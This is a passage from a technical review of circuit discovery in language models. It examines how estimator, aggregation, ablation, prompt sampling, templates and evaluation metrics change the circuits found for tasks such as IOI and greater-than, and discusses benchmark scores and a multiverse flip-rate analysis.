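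Only the seed differed between these runs, so neither the prompts nor the metric can explain the disagreement. The three-unit network shows how it can arise. Once z₂ reaches zero, any z₁ and z₃ that add up to 1 give the correct output, and small differences early in training can decide which unit survives. But some of the disputed edges may have little effect, since the IOI circuits had roughly 800 edges, enough to include many that hardly change the KL divergence. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some components are vital and others redundant.

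### Seven scoring set-ups on one model

Méloux and colleagues varied the scoring settings of the EAP family on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. They changed three things:

- **The estimator.** Besides EAP and two versions of EAP-IG, with a path between inputs or between activations, they tried a two-point version that averages the gradients at the clean and corrupted ends.
- **The aggregation.** The score of an edge is either the sum or the median of its effects on individual prompts.
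- **The replacement value.** It comes from the corrupted prompt, from a mean, or from a separate mean for each token position.

The error in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's. Overlap is measured against a median circuit calculated from all seven set-ups, so a circuit with an overlap of 1.000 is identical to the median circuit.

| Estimator | Aggregation | Replacement | Greater-than: edges | Error | Overlap | IOI: edges | Error | Overlap |
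|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Sum | Corrupted | 23 | 0.20 | 0.417 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.286 |
| EAP-IG, activations | Sum | Corrupted | 17 | 0.20 | 0.098 | 12 | 0.69 | 0.125 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Median | Corrupted | 10 | 0.20 | 0.086 | 6 | 0.69 | 1.000 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Mean | 28 | 0.19 | 1.000 | 7 | 0.72 | 0.182 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Mean by position | 33 | 0.41 | 0.298 | 6 | 0.82 | 1.000 |
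| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Corrupted | 16 | 0.20 | 0.571 | 7 | 0.69 | 0.182 |
| Two-point | Sum | Corrupted | 16 | 0.20 | 0.419 | 9 | 0.69 | 0.071 |

The overlaps look dramatic partly because the circuits are tiny. The lowest value for IOI, 0.071, comes from circuits of six and nine edges that share one edge. The lowest for greater-than, 0.086, comes from circuits of 10 and 28 edges that share three. Even if the 28-edge circuit had contained all 10 edges of the smaller one, their overlap would have been only 0.36.

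The circuit sizes also help to identify which setting matters. On greater-than, switching from means to corrupted values with everything else fixed gives an overlap of 0.571, or 16/28, so the change only removed edges, reducing the circuit from 28 to 16. Switching from the sum to the median as well gives a 10-edge circuit that shares at most three edges with the 16-edge one. The overlap of 0.086 is therefore due more to the aggregation than to the replacement value.

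Ranking edges by the sum of their effects across prompts can give a very different order from ranking them by the median. Suppose one edge has effects of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 on five prompts, and another has an effect of 0.6 on each. The first ranks higher by sum (5 against 3) but lower by median (0 against 0.6). Using the sum instead of the median therefore favours edges with large effects on a few prompts over edges that matter on most of them.

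The IOI results are weak evidence that a model can have several good circuits, because the circuits, which have 3 to 12 edges, give a different answer from the model on 69–82% of prompts. Part of the disagreement is therefore between circuits that do not do the task. The subject-verb agreement circuits overlap more, at 0.53 or higher, but their errors are also high, at 0.73 to 0.76.

Six of the seven greater-than circuits have an error of about 0.20, which makes them harder to dismiss. But the five that use corrupted values all have the same error to two decimal places, although they range from 10 to 23 edges and some share few edges with the median circuit. On IOI, every circuit with corrupted values has an error of 0.69, whether it has 3 edges or 12. These scores may mostly reflect the ablated model and depend little on which edges remain. Scoring a circuit with no edges would test this.

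The results for GPT-2 small are more reassuring. On IOI, the errors range from 0.10 to 0.14, and three of the set-ups return the same 20 edges even though they differ in aggregation and replacement value. The main exception is EAP-IG with a path between activations. It returns five edges, only one of which is in the median circuit. Its overlap is 0.042 and its error is 0.10.

A low overlap needs checking because it can come entirely from a difference in circuit size. For the base version of Llama-3.2-1B, the lowest overlap on IOI is 0.016, for a circuit of 448 edges compared with a median circuit of seven. Since 7/448 is 0.016, the larger circuit contains all seven edges.

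### The amplitude of the noise

Méloux and colleagues added noise to the token embeddings of GPT-2 small at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5 and found that the circuits changed with the amplitude. The overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at an amplitude of about 0.2.

Méloux and colleagues argue that different noise amplitudes test different things, since the components that respond to a slight disturbance need not be those that respond to a large one. On this view, circuits found at amplitudes of 0.01 and 5 can differ without either being wrong. But the overlap is least predictable around 0.2, which is a problem for anyone who uses noise near that level. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing a range of amplitudes to see which parts of the circuit persist.

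### How MIB scores a method across sizes

The MIB benchmark avoids choosing one threshold by testing each method at many sizes. Mueller and colleagues have the method produce ten circuits, containing at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's edges. They measure the faithfulness f of each circuit, with the logit difference as the metric, and combine the results into two scores:

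CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk,

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk,

where C_k is the circuit with a share k of the edges and k runs from 0 to 1. The ten circuits give an approximation to each integral. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the average faithfulness over all sizes, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the average gap from 1, and lower is better.

These averages give little weight to small circuits, because sizes up to 1% make up only a hundredth of the range. Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 1% and a perfect 1 from 2% upwards. Its CMD would still be excellent, at about 0.014. In GPT-2 small, 1% of the edges is about 325, already more than most people would want to study by hand. A good CMD is therefore weak evidence of the quality of a 200-edge circuit.

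### Signed and absolute scores

A researcher also has to decide what to do with negative scores. Suppose four edges have additive effects on the logit difference: A +3, B −2.5, C +1 and D −0.5. The full model's effect is then 1.

| Edges kept | By signed score | Faithfulness | By absolute score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | A | 3 |
| 2 | A, C | 4 | A, B | 0.5 |
| 3 | A, C, D | 3.5 | A, B, C | 1.5 |
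| 4 | All | 1 | All | 1 |

The signed ranking puts helpful edges first and the strongest suppressor, B, last. The absolute ranking puts B second. The two-edge circuits therefore share only A, for an overlap of 0.33, although both rankings use the same edge scores.

MIB ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*). In the paper's EAP-IG baseline results on IOI, the two rankings gave circuits that behaved very differently. The signed ranking had a CPR of 2.49 in GPT-2 small, so its circuits had an average effect about two and a half times the full model's. In Gemma-2-2B, its CPR was 5.62. The absolute ranking had a CMD of only 0.03 in GPT-2 small and 0.07 in Gemma, so its circuits' effects were close to the full model's on average.

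In Mueller and colleagues' view, researchers can use CPR to find what supports a behaviour, but should use CMD to explain everything the model does on the task, including what works against the right answer.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalise a method for correctly identifying suppressors. Their absolute scores are large, so they enter the circuit early and can pull its faithfulness well below 1. In the table, adding B takes the faithfulness from 3 to 0.5. But leaving B out, as the signed ranking does, gives 4, which is much further from 1. The difficulty arises because the listed effects largely cancel, so any cutoff can separate a helper from the suppressor that offsets it.

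Nikankin and colleagues tried a compromise that fills a fixed share of the circuit by highest positive score and the rest by absolute score. On the validation prompts for IOI in GPT-2 small, this reduced CMD from 0.041 to 0.022, but on easy science questions in Gemma it worsened CMD from 0.042 to 0.055. The best share varied by model and task, so the compromise adds another setting to tune.

An edge's score can also change sign from one sample of prompts to another. Across ten samples, 9.1% of the edges with non-zero average scores in GPT-2 small had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others. Nikankin and colleagues tried dropping edges with inconsistent scores. On the same IOI validation prompts, this improved CPR, raising it from 2.93 to 3.19, but worsened CMD, which more than doubled from 0.041 to 0.097.

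Nikankin and colleagues also replaced greedy edge selection with integer linear programming, which finds the connected circuit with the highest total score for a given number of edges. Total scores rose substantially, but faithfulness improved only slightly, and it got worse on some tasks. The researchers take this as a sign that EAP-IG scores do not match the edges' true importance.

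## Does a new sample or a rewording of the prompts give a new circuit?

A researcher who has fixed the metric, the corruption, the ablation and the circuit size still has to choose prompts. Another researcher could use the same settings but put different names in the sentences or word them differently. Either change can alter the circuit. New prompts of the same kind shift the average over prompts by chance, while new wording may change what the model does.

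### An average and a cut-off

An edge's average score over a sample of n prompts differs by chance from its true mean. The typical size of this error is the standard error,

SE(e) = σ(e) / √n,

where σ(e) is the standard deviation of the edge's scores from prompt to prompt.

The error matters mainly near the cut-off. Suppose a circuit has room for only one of two edges, A with a true mean of 0.050 and B with 0.046 (invented numbers). The figures in the table are for the case where the two edges' errors are independent and roughly normal.

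| σ of each edge | Prompts | SE of A | SE of B | Chance that B outranks A | Chance that two samples pick different edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half its mean | 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 12% | 21% |
| Equal to its mean | 100 | 0.0050 | 0.0046 | 28% | 40% |
| Equal to its mean | 1,600 | 0.0013 | 0.0012 | 1% | 2% |

In the middle row, the sample estimates each edge's effect to within about 10%, yet two researchers would disagree about the last edge 40% of the time. If 40 edges of a 200-edge circuit change this way, the overlap falls to 160/240, or 0.67, even though each new edge has almost the same effect as the one it replaced.

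### How much scores and circuits vary between samples

Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of ablating each edge in GPT-2 small on individual IOI and greater-than prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. When they estimated the same effects with EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds variation of its own.

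They conclude that the signal is too weak to identify stable circuits from a small sample. That is a fair concern for edges with nearly equal scores, but the variation between single prompts overstates the problem. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces a standard deviation of 100% to a standard error of 10%, which is enough to distinguish a strong edge from a weak one.

Méloux and colleagues tested how whole circuits change by running EAP-IG on three kinds of altered dataset. For the bootstrap, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement. For the other two, they generated fresh datasets and paraphrased the prompts. The table gives the average overlap between pairs of circuits.

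| Task | Model | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
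| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Average | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

Two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges at an overlap of 0.561, and about 88% at 0.790.

Circuits for Llama-3.2-1B are less stable than those for GPT-2 small on both tasks that have figures for the two models, and Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that circuits are harder to identify in larger models. The evidence for this is weak. On IOI, the bootstrap circuits for Llama-3.2-1B give a different answer from the model on 66% of prompts, which means much of the disagreement is between circuits that don't do the task. The perfect stability score for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement is also odd. The KL divergence reported with it is zero, so the circuits should always give the same answer as the model, but the reported error is 8%.

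Resampling the same prompts changes the circuit more than rewriting them does. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But a fresh dataset also brings sampling noise. A bootstrap is meant to imitate the variation between fresh samples of the same size, so the first two columns should be close. A gap as large as 0.39 against 0.86 suggests that the datasets also differed in size or variety. The errors are further evidence of this, because the 66% for Llama-3.2-1B on IOI falls to 15% with fresh datasets and 16% with paraphrases.

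Paraphrasing may also have an advantage if the new versions keep the original names and places, because both datasets then share the same sampling errors. An edge that passed the cut-off because of an unusual set of names would pass it again. The missing rows for subject-verb agreement do not explain the high average for paraphrases, since the gap is even wider on the five rows with all three figures, where the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

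The circuits also disagree more about some edges than others. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for greater-than in GPT-2 small while varying the sampling and the scoring settings together. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. The most common edge, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, was in 92% of the circuits, and the fiftieth most common was in 49%. Jaccard overlap weights all edges equally, so it can be low even when a core set of edges recurs in most circuits and only the others vary.

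### One task in several templates

A wide spread of scores need not be noise. Suppose an edge scores 0.1 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half. Its mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, like those of edge A in the middle row of the first table. More prompts would give a more precise average, but that average still wouldn't match the edge's score on either half.

Wu and colleagues found this kind of division between templates, which are sentence frames with slots for the nouns, names or verbs. They used CEAP to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts, written in many templates. The templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common, though circuits within each group overlapped substantially. They also found that circuits depended on the template in the IOI and greater-than tasks, and in Pythia-160M.

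They chose circuit sizes at which the average unfaithfulness was below 0.2, which makes it unlikely that the circuits differ just because they are unfaithful. The exception is IOI in GPT-2 small, where even circuits of 6,000 edges, almost a fifth of the graph, missed that target.

A circuit found on one prompt can fail on another. Wu and colleagues found a circuit on "The senators like to watch television shows and" and tested it on "The teachers the parent". The circuits for these two prompts have an overlap of 0.13. On the "teachers" prompt, the full model gives the correct verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong one, and the prompt's own circuit gives it a probability 0.07 higher. The "senators" circuit favours the wrong form by 0.22. The "teachers" circuit did much better on the "senators" prompt, where it favours the correct form by 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the full model.

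However, these templates differ in more than wording. The verb must agree with the last word in "The teachers the parent", but with a noun near the start in the "senators" prompt, so attention heads must carry information about whether that noun is singular or plural across several positions. The corrupted prompts also change the last word in one case and an early word in the other, and that difference alone affects which components can receive a score. Wu and colleagues do not separate the effects of these differences, so their result does not show that swapping in a synonym would produce a new circuit.

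### Families of IOI prompts

Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, varied the wording and structure of IOI prompts separately. They combined 15 wordings with two name orders and sampled 100 prompts for each combination, 3,000 in all. In the ABBA order, the prompt introduces "Mary and John" and then John gives something to Mary. In the BABA order, it introduces "John and Mary" instead.

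Their method, ACC++, needs no corrupted prompts. It starts with the components that directly raise the logit of the right answer. For each attention head among them, it looks for a small set of earlier signals that the head needs to attend to the same token, then repeats the search further back. This gives one circuit for every prompt the model answers correctly. Franco and colleagues then grouped the circuits by Jaccard overlap.

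In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they grouped mainly by wording and showed little split by name order. In Gemma-2-2B, both factors had only a weak influence. A distinction that matters in one model may therefore not matter in another, and rewording the prompts can change the circuit.

The families separated most clearly when Franco and colleagues recorded the direction of each signal as well as the edge that carries it. Edges or components alone gave less distinct groups, so the families differ partly in the signals their edges carry. In GPT-2 small, name mover 9.9 belongs to the typical circuit for both name orders, ABBA and BABA, but receives different signals in each. In one BABA prompt, where "Jack and Kelly" comes before a gift from Jack, several heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and 9.9 then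 attends to "Kelly". In the ABBA order the answer is the first name, and the model seems to find it through more general cues about parallel structure. Language models wrote the descriptions of these signals, so this account of the mechanism is a hypothesis.

Franco and colleagues suggest that such families could explain some of the instability that Méloux and colleagues reported. This is plausible for small datasets, because a random sample of 100 prompts from an even mix will often contain 45 or 55 ABBA prompts, and this imbalance favours the edges of one family. The effect shrinks as the sample grows, and a researcher can remove it by keeping the proportions constant.

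### Pooled circuits can hide the differences

The overlap of 0.799 between paraphrases and the near-zero overlap between templates come from very different experiments.

| | Méloux and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Each circuit comes from | A whole dataset | One prompt |
| Change between circuits | A paraphrase of the prompts | A different template, sometimes with a different grammatical structure |
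| Subject-verb agreement | Not tested with paraphrases | The task with almost no overlap between groups |

Pooling prompts could by itself make circuits from different samples overlap more than circuits from single prompts. Suppose a model uses 100 edges for one template and 100 different edges for another. A 200-edge circuit found on an even mix of the two templates would contain both sets, so two such samples would give the same circuit and an overlap of 1. Circuits for two single prompts, one from each template, would have an overlap of 0.

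In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately produced this effect by mixing two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding. In the entity binding task, the model reads what several boxes contain and must name the object in one of them. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept 5% of the edges.

| Prompts used for discovery | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
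|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit works on both. The mixed circuit shares 28% of its edges with both single-task circuits, 15% with only the addition circuit, and 55% with only the entity-binding circuit. The remaining 2% are in neither. Its faithfulness does not reveal that it combines two mechanisms.

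Rai and colleagues also ran an experiment that falls between the other two designs. They wrote variants of each task, used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant, and compared the circuits for 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models. Pooling the prompts within each variant averages out much of the noise of single prompts without mixing the variants. The median overlap between the two circuits in a pair was about 0.5, well below the figure for paraphrases.

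In 43 of the 136 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant about as well as that variant's own circuit. In 86 pairs only one of the two did, and in 7 neither did. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, and many variants change more than the wording, for example by adding a third person to IOI. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. By contrast, circuits transferred both ways in all nine pairs for completing a repeated sequence.

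The unit of analysis matters as much as the pooling. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also finds a circuit for each prompt, with 1,000 prompts per task across six tasks and five models. It measures consistency as the share of components in a prompt's circuit that appear in at least half of the circuits for that task. With EAP-IG, the median was 88.6% for circuits of attention heads and MLPs but only 3.9% for circuits of single neurons. The 88.6% is partly due to components shared across tasks, since the head-and-MLP circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

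### Sparse training as a remedy

A model with fewer connections might have to handle all templates in the same way. Wu and colleagues tested this idea on small code-writing models that Gao and colleagues trained in 2025 with most weights held at zero, which makes their circuits smaller. One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the other is to continue correctly after "else" or "elif". The table gives the average overlap between single-prompt circuits from different templates, where each circuit contains about 5.2% of the edges.

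| Model | Quotation marks | Else or elif |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.369 | 0.393 |
| 14.8 million non-zero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| 3.7 million non-zero weights | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| 0.9 million non-zero weights | 0.342 | 0.450 |
| 3.7 million non-zero weights, with sparse activations as well | 0.257 | 0.329 |

The fairest comparison is between the dense model and the one with 3.7 million non-zero weights, because they predict text about equally well. The sparse model's overlap is lower on quotation marks and almost the same on the other task, so sparsity did not merge the circuits.

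Among the models with sparse weights only, overlap rises as the number of weights falls, but the overlap between circuits for the two different tasks rises by a similar amount. A model with very few weights may reuse the same parts for everything, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether any of the increase reflects a shared algorithm.

### Is a task the right unit?

These results undermine the usual assumption that a model has one circuit for each task. One response is to define circuits for smaller groups of prompts. Franco and colleagues represent each family by the circuit with the smallest average distance from the others. Rai and colleagues group the prompts first, then run an ordinary discovery method on each group. To form the groups, they list the edges that account for 99% of the total attribution on each prompt, compress each list to 20 numbers, and cluster the results.

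The clustering separated prompts from different tasks perfectly. It also largely separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. On the other pairs, circuits from the clusters were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. Rai and colleagues had to supply the number of groups within a task because their automatic criterion split the prompts too finely. Clustering can suggest where mechanisms differ, but it depends on the same attribution scores whose errors make circuits unstable.

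Wu and colleagues doubt that a task, as people define it, is a natural unit for a model. A person can solve every IOI prompt with one procedure, but the model seems to use several redundant ones. They propose defining a task as a set of prompts that engage the same circuit. They argue that, because people can always write new templates, a complete circuit for a task in the ordinary sense may be impossible to find, and steering a model through a known circuit may fail on an unfamiliar template.

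Their definition requires a standard for when two circuits are the same. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, shows how much the result depends on that standard. He divided addition problems into 64 kinds by the number of digits in each operand and scored every edge of Gemma-2-2B on each kind, without applying a cut-off. He then linked any two kinds whose edge rankings had a correlation above a chosen level. At a level of 0.4, all 64 kinds formed one family. At 0.6 they formed about five, and close to 1 each kind was its own family. The families seem to reflect something real, because problems with the longer number first fell into different families from those with the longer number second, and the model's accuracy on the two sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points.

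The argument from endless templates also depends on new templates continuing to bring new circuits, and they haven't always done so. The many agreement templates fell into two groups in GPT-2 small, and so did the 30 combinations of wording and name order for IOI. If most unseen templates fell into known groups, a few circuits could cover the task. Researchers could test this by grouping some templates and checking whether the resulting circuits work on the rest. A single pooled circuit might even remain faithful throughout, as the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding did, but reading it as one algorithm would be a mistake.

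## How far can two defensible analyses of one task disagree?

Most of the experiments so far changed one setting at a time, but two researchers working independently would probably differ in several. Mahale (August 2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, therefore varied the settings together on IOI in GPT-2 small and counted how often two analyses led to different claims about where in the model the behaviour lies.

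### A method from psychology

Psychologists call this design a multiverse analysis. They list the decisions an analysis requires and the defensible options for each, then run every combination. The psychologists who introduced the method in 2016 re-examined a published finding that the effect of fertility on women's religiosity depends on whether they are in a relationship. They combined different ways to identify the fertile days, classify relationships and exclude participants. Only 7 of the 120 combinations gave a statistically significant result.

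Real analysts can differ this much too. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a project in which 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on one brain-imaging dataset. No two teams prepared the images the same way, and their conclusions varied.

Mahale also pre-registered the grid of settings and the main measures, so he could not choose them afterwards to make the disagreement look larger or smaller.

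### From settings to a statement

A specification is a choice of one option on each of seven axes, including the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the random seed, the discovery objective (the quantity used to rank the edges) and the metric used to evaluate the circuit. Every option comes from a published implementation. Mahale ran all 15,840 specifications with auto_circuit, the software library that Miller and colleagues released with their study of ablations.

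A threshold rule selects the circuit's size for each specification from ten sizes between 10 and 10,000 edges, so size is not an axis. Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a circuit that Mahale could turn into a statement.

Fixed code, rather than a language model, writes the statement. It gives the circuit's band of layers and its size class, for example that the behaviour lies in a small circuit in the late layers. The same circuit always gives the same statement, so two statements cannot differ in wording alone.

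The format follows Annex IV of the EU AI Act, which sets out the technical documentation for high-risk AI systems. Providers must describe how a system reaches its decisions, and Mahale considers circuit discovery the most developed way to get such evidence from inside a model. He asks whether two competent analysts with the same system and software would file the same statement. The experiment is informative about circuit discovery even if no provider files a circuit.

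### The flip rate

Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs of specifications that give different statements. If N specifications produce a statement and n_c of them give statement c, the flip rate is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)],

where the sum runs over the different statements.

Suppose that five of ten analyses place the behaviour in the early layers, three in the late layers and two in the middle. Ten analyses form 45 pairs. The two analyses in a pair agree in 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 cases, so the flip rate is 31/45, or 69%.

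Mahale also reports the share of specifications that produce the most common statement, which is 50% in this example. He proposes letting a provider file a statement only if this share is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerance for disagreement. A regulator who tolerates 10% disagreement would require at least 90% of the specifications to produce the same statement.

### Disagreement across the grid

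In GPT-2 small, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement came from 41.1% of the specifications, so it would pass Mahale's test only if the regulator tolerated 59% disagreement. Of the two most common statements, one placed the behaviour in the early layers and the other placed it in the late layers.

These two statements could both be partly right, although they look contradictory. In the manual IOI circuit, the duplicate token heads are in the first few layers and the name movers are in layers 9 and 10. If each analysis captured mostly a different stage, their results would point to different layers, and summarizing each result as a single band would hide any contribution from the other stage.

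The median Jaccard overlap between two circuits was 4%, and the prompts that one circuit got right were almost unrelated to those that another got right. The low overlap is much less striking given how widely the circuits vary in size. About 60% of them have either 10 edges or 10,000, and a 10-edge circuit cannot overlap a 10,000-edge one by more than 0.1%. Based on the number of circuits at each size, about 47% of all pairs could not exceed 4% even if the smaller circuit lay entirely within the larger. The median is therefore weak evidence about whether circuits of similar size share edges.

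Méloux and colleagues found more agreement on the same task and model when they varied only the scoring settings.

### What determines the size

Mahale divided the variance in circuit size among the axes and found that 78.8% of it came from the interaction between ablation and corruption, that is, from how the effect of one choice depends on the other.

One reason to expect this is that ablations differ in where they get their replacement values, as auto_circuit's *Ablation activations* documents. Zero ablation never uses the corrupted prompts, while resample ablation can take every replacement value from them. Means over a dataset can use clean prompts, corrupted prompts or both. Changing "Sally" to the swapped name therefore matters a great deal for some ablations and not at all for others.

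The two choices also affect how many edges the circuit needs to reach the required score. A few may be enough if the replacement activations still contain some useful information. The circuit may need many more if those activations push the output towards the wrong name, as they do with the swap.

### What determines the statement

The metric influenced the statement more than any other single axis did. Comparing only specifications with the same metric reduced the flip rate from 73.2% to 59.4%. Most of the disagreement remained, so standardizing only the metric would not solve the problem.

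Two of the four metrics are sufficiency and comprehensiveness. An earlier paper, Mahale (2026), in *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, defines them for a set of attention heads:

sufficiency = (sum of the heads' contributions) / LD_clean,

comprehensiveness = 1 − LD_ablated / LD_clean.

Here LD_clean is the logit difference of the intact model, and LD_ablated is the logit difference after removing the heads. Sufficiency measures how much of the answer the heads account for, and comprehensiveness measures how much the model loses without them.

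On 50 IOI prompts, six heads in layers 7 to 10 of GPT-2 small scored 100% on sufficiency but only 22% on comprehensiveness. Six randomly chosen heads scored lower on sufficiency, at 47%, but slightly higher on comprehensiveness, at 29%. Mahale attributes the low comprehensiveness to backup mechanisms.

The 100% sufficiency score is also less impressive than it looks. In patching, the six heads accounted for 61.4% of the gap between the corrupted logit difference of −3.53 and the clean one of 3.36, or about 4.2 logits. That is more than the 3.36 in the denominator of sufficiency. The score was exactly 100% on every prompt, presumably because it was capped.

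The metric affects where the circuit lies, perhaps partly because sufficiency favours heads that contribute strongly to the answer, such as the name movers in the late layers, while comprehensiveness favours parts that nothing else can replace, which may lie elsewhere. The analysis choice that most affects a circuit's size need not be the one that most affects its location. Two circuits of 10 edges can lie in different layers, and circuits of 5,000 and 10,000 edges can fit the same description of location.

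### Circuits of the same size

The statement includes a size class, so two analyses can disagree even if they place the behaviour in the same layers. Mahale therefore removed size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of edges. The flip rate fell to 27.1%, a much larger drop than fixing any of the seven axes produced.

Some of this drop may be due to similar settings rather than to size itself. Size depends strongly on the ablation and the corruption, so two circuits of the same size are more likely to come from similar settings.

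The average also hides a sharp division between small and large circuits. The table includes Mahale's control, which applies the same rule to random circuits.

| Edges | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
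| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement. Random circuits of those sizes also agreed perfectly, so this agreement is not evidence that the analyses found the same mechanism. A circuit with 10,000 edges contains almost a third of the graph and probably extends through most of the layers whatever the settings. Without these two sizes, the flip rate among circuits of equal size is about 45%, which is the more relevant figure for anyone who wants a circuit small enough to study.

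At every size up to 200 edges, discovered circuits agreed more often than random ones. Discovery therefore finds some consistent information about location, though not enough for two analysts to rely on getting the same answer. Pooling all sizes can make discovery look worse than choosing edges at random, because random circuits disagreed less than discovered ones in the pooled results.

Between 500 and 2,000 edges, random circuits agreed more often than discovered ones. A large random sample of edges is spread through the network in much the same way every time, so it nearly always gets the same statement. Discovered circuits are concentrated in particular places, which vary with the settings. The random circuits' higher agreement doesn't make them better explanations.

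### Are the options interchangeable?

A multiverse analysis is easiest to interpret if all the options are equally good ways to answer the same question. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, warn that researchers often assume this without checking. Suppose an analysis has five decisions with two options each, and one option is clearly better in each. Only 1 of the 32 combinations is then fully justified, and including the other 31 can make a sound result look fragile.

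They call a decision Type E when there is good reason to regard its options as equivalent, Type N when there is good reason not to, and Type U when it is uncertain. The random seed is the clearest Type E decision in Mahale's grid, because nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are not equivalent, because they measure different properties of a circuit. Some ablations and corruptions are not equivalent either, and Miller and colleagues treat the ablation as part of the task's definition. Much of the 73.2% could therefore come from analysts who correctly answered different questions.

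Whether this is a flaw depends on what the flip rate is meant to show. It is too high as a measure of how uncertain researchers are about one well-defined mechanism. But a regulator who reads that a behaviour lies in the late layers may not know which question the analyst asked. If filings leave out the metric and the ablation, two of them can conflict even though both analyses are sound, which is the situation Mahale set out to study. Reporting those settings would remove some of the apparent conflict without changing any circuit.

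The flip rate also weights every surviving specification equally, so it is the chance that two analysts disagree if each picks one at random. Real analysts often copy settings from well-known papers or use the software's defaults, so they might agree more often.

### Discarded specifications and other limits

Mahale discarded 52.3% of the specifications because they produced no statement. He had set the threshold rule in advance and did not repair the cases that failed. One of the library's seven discovery objectives did not run on IOI. It was probably the mean squared error option in auto_circuit's *Mask gradient*, which compares the model's scores directly with the stored answers. For IOI, those answers are token identifiers, so the comparison is meaningless.

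More specifications were discarded for some metrics than for others, which can make the flip rate too high or too low. Suppose there are two metrics, each always leads to the same statement, and the two statements differ. If equal numbers of specifications remain for each metric, the flip rate is about 50%, but if 90% of the remaining specifications use one metric, it is only 18%.

However, missing statements cannot explain all the disagreement. Even if every discarded specification had given the most common statement, the flip rate over the whole grid would still have been about 46%. That figure includes differences in size class, so it is not a lower limit for disagreement about location alone.

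Adding defensible options that the library lacks, such as optimal ablation, would lower the 73.2% flip rate if they mostly gave a statement that was already common. Mahale's argument that their absence makes 73.2% a lower bound for the field therefore doesn't hold.

The 95% confidence interval, from 72.5% to 73.8%, is narrow because the grid contains many specifications. It does not cover other models, tasks or software, since Mahale tested only one of each. The experiment shows that published settings can lead to conflicting statements about the same behaviour, and that fixing the metric or the circuit size does not remove the conflict. How common such conflicts are elsewhere remains unknown from this experiment. Mahale has pre-registered a smaller grid for Pythia-160M but had not run it when he published these results.

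## Can one model hold several circuits that score equally well?

Some circuits for the same task differ even though they pass the same test under the same ablation. The test and ablation cannot explain the difference, so the model itself seems to have more than one circuit for the task.

### A definition with a tolerance

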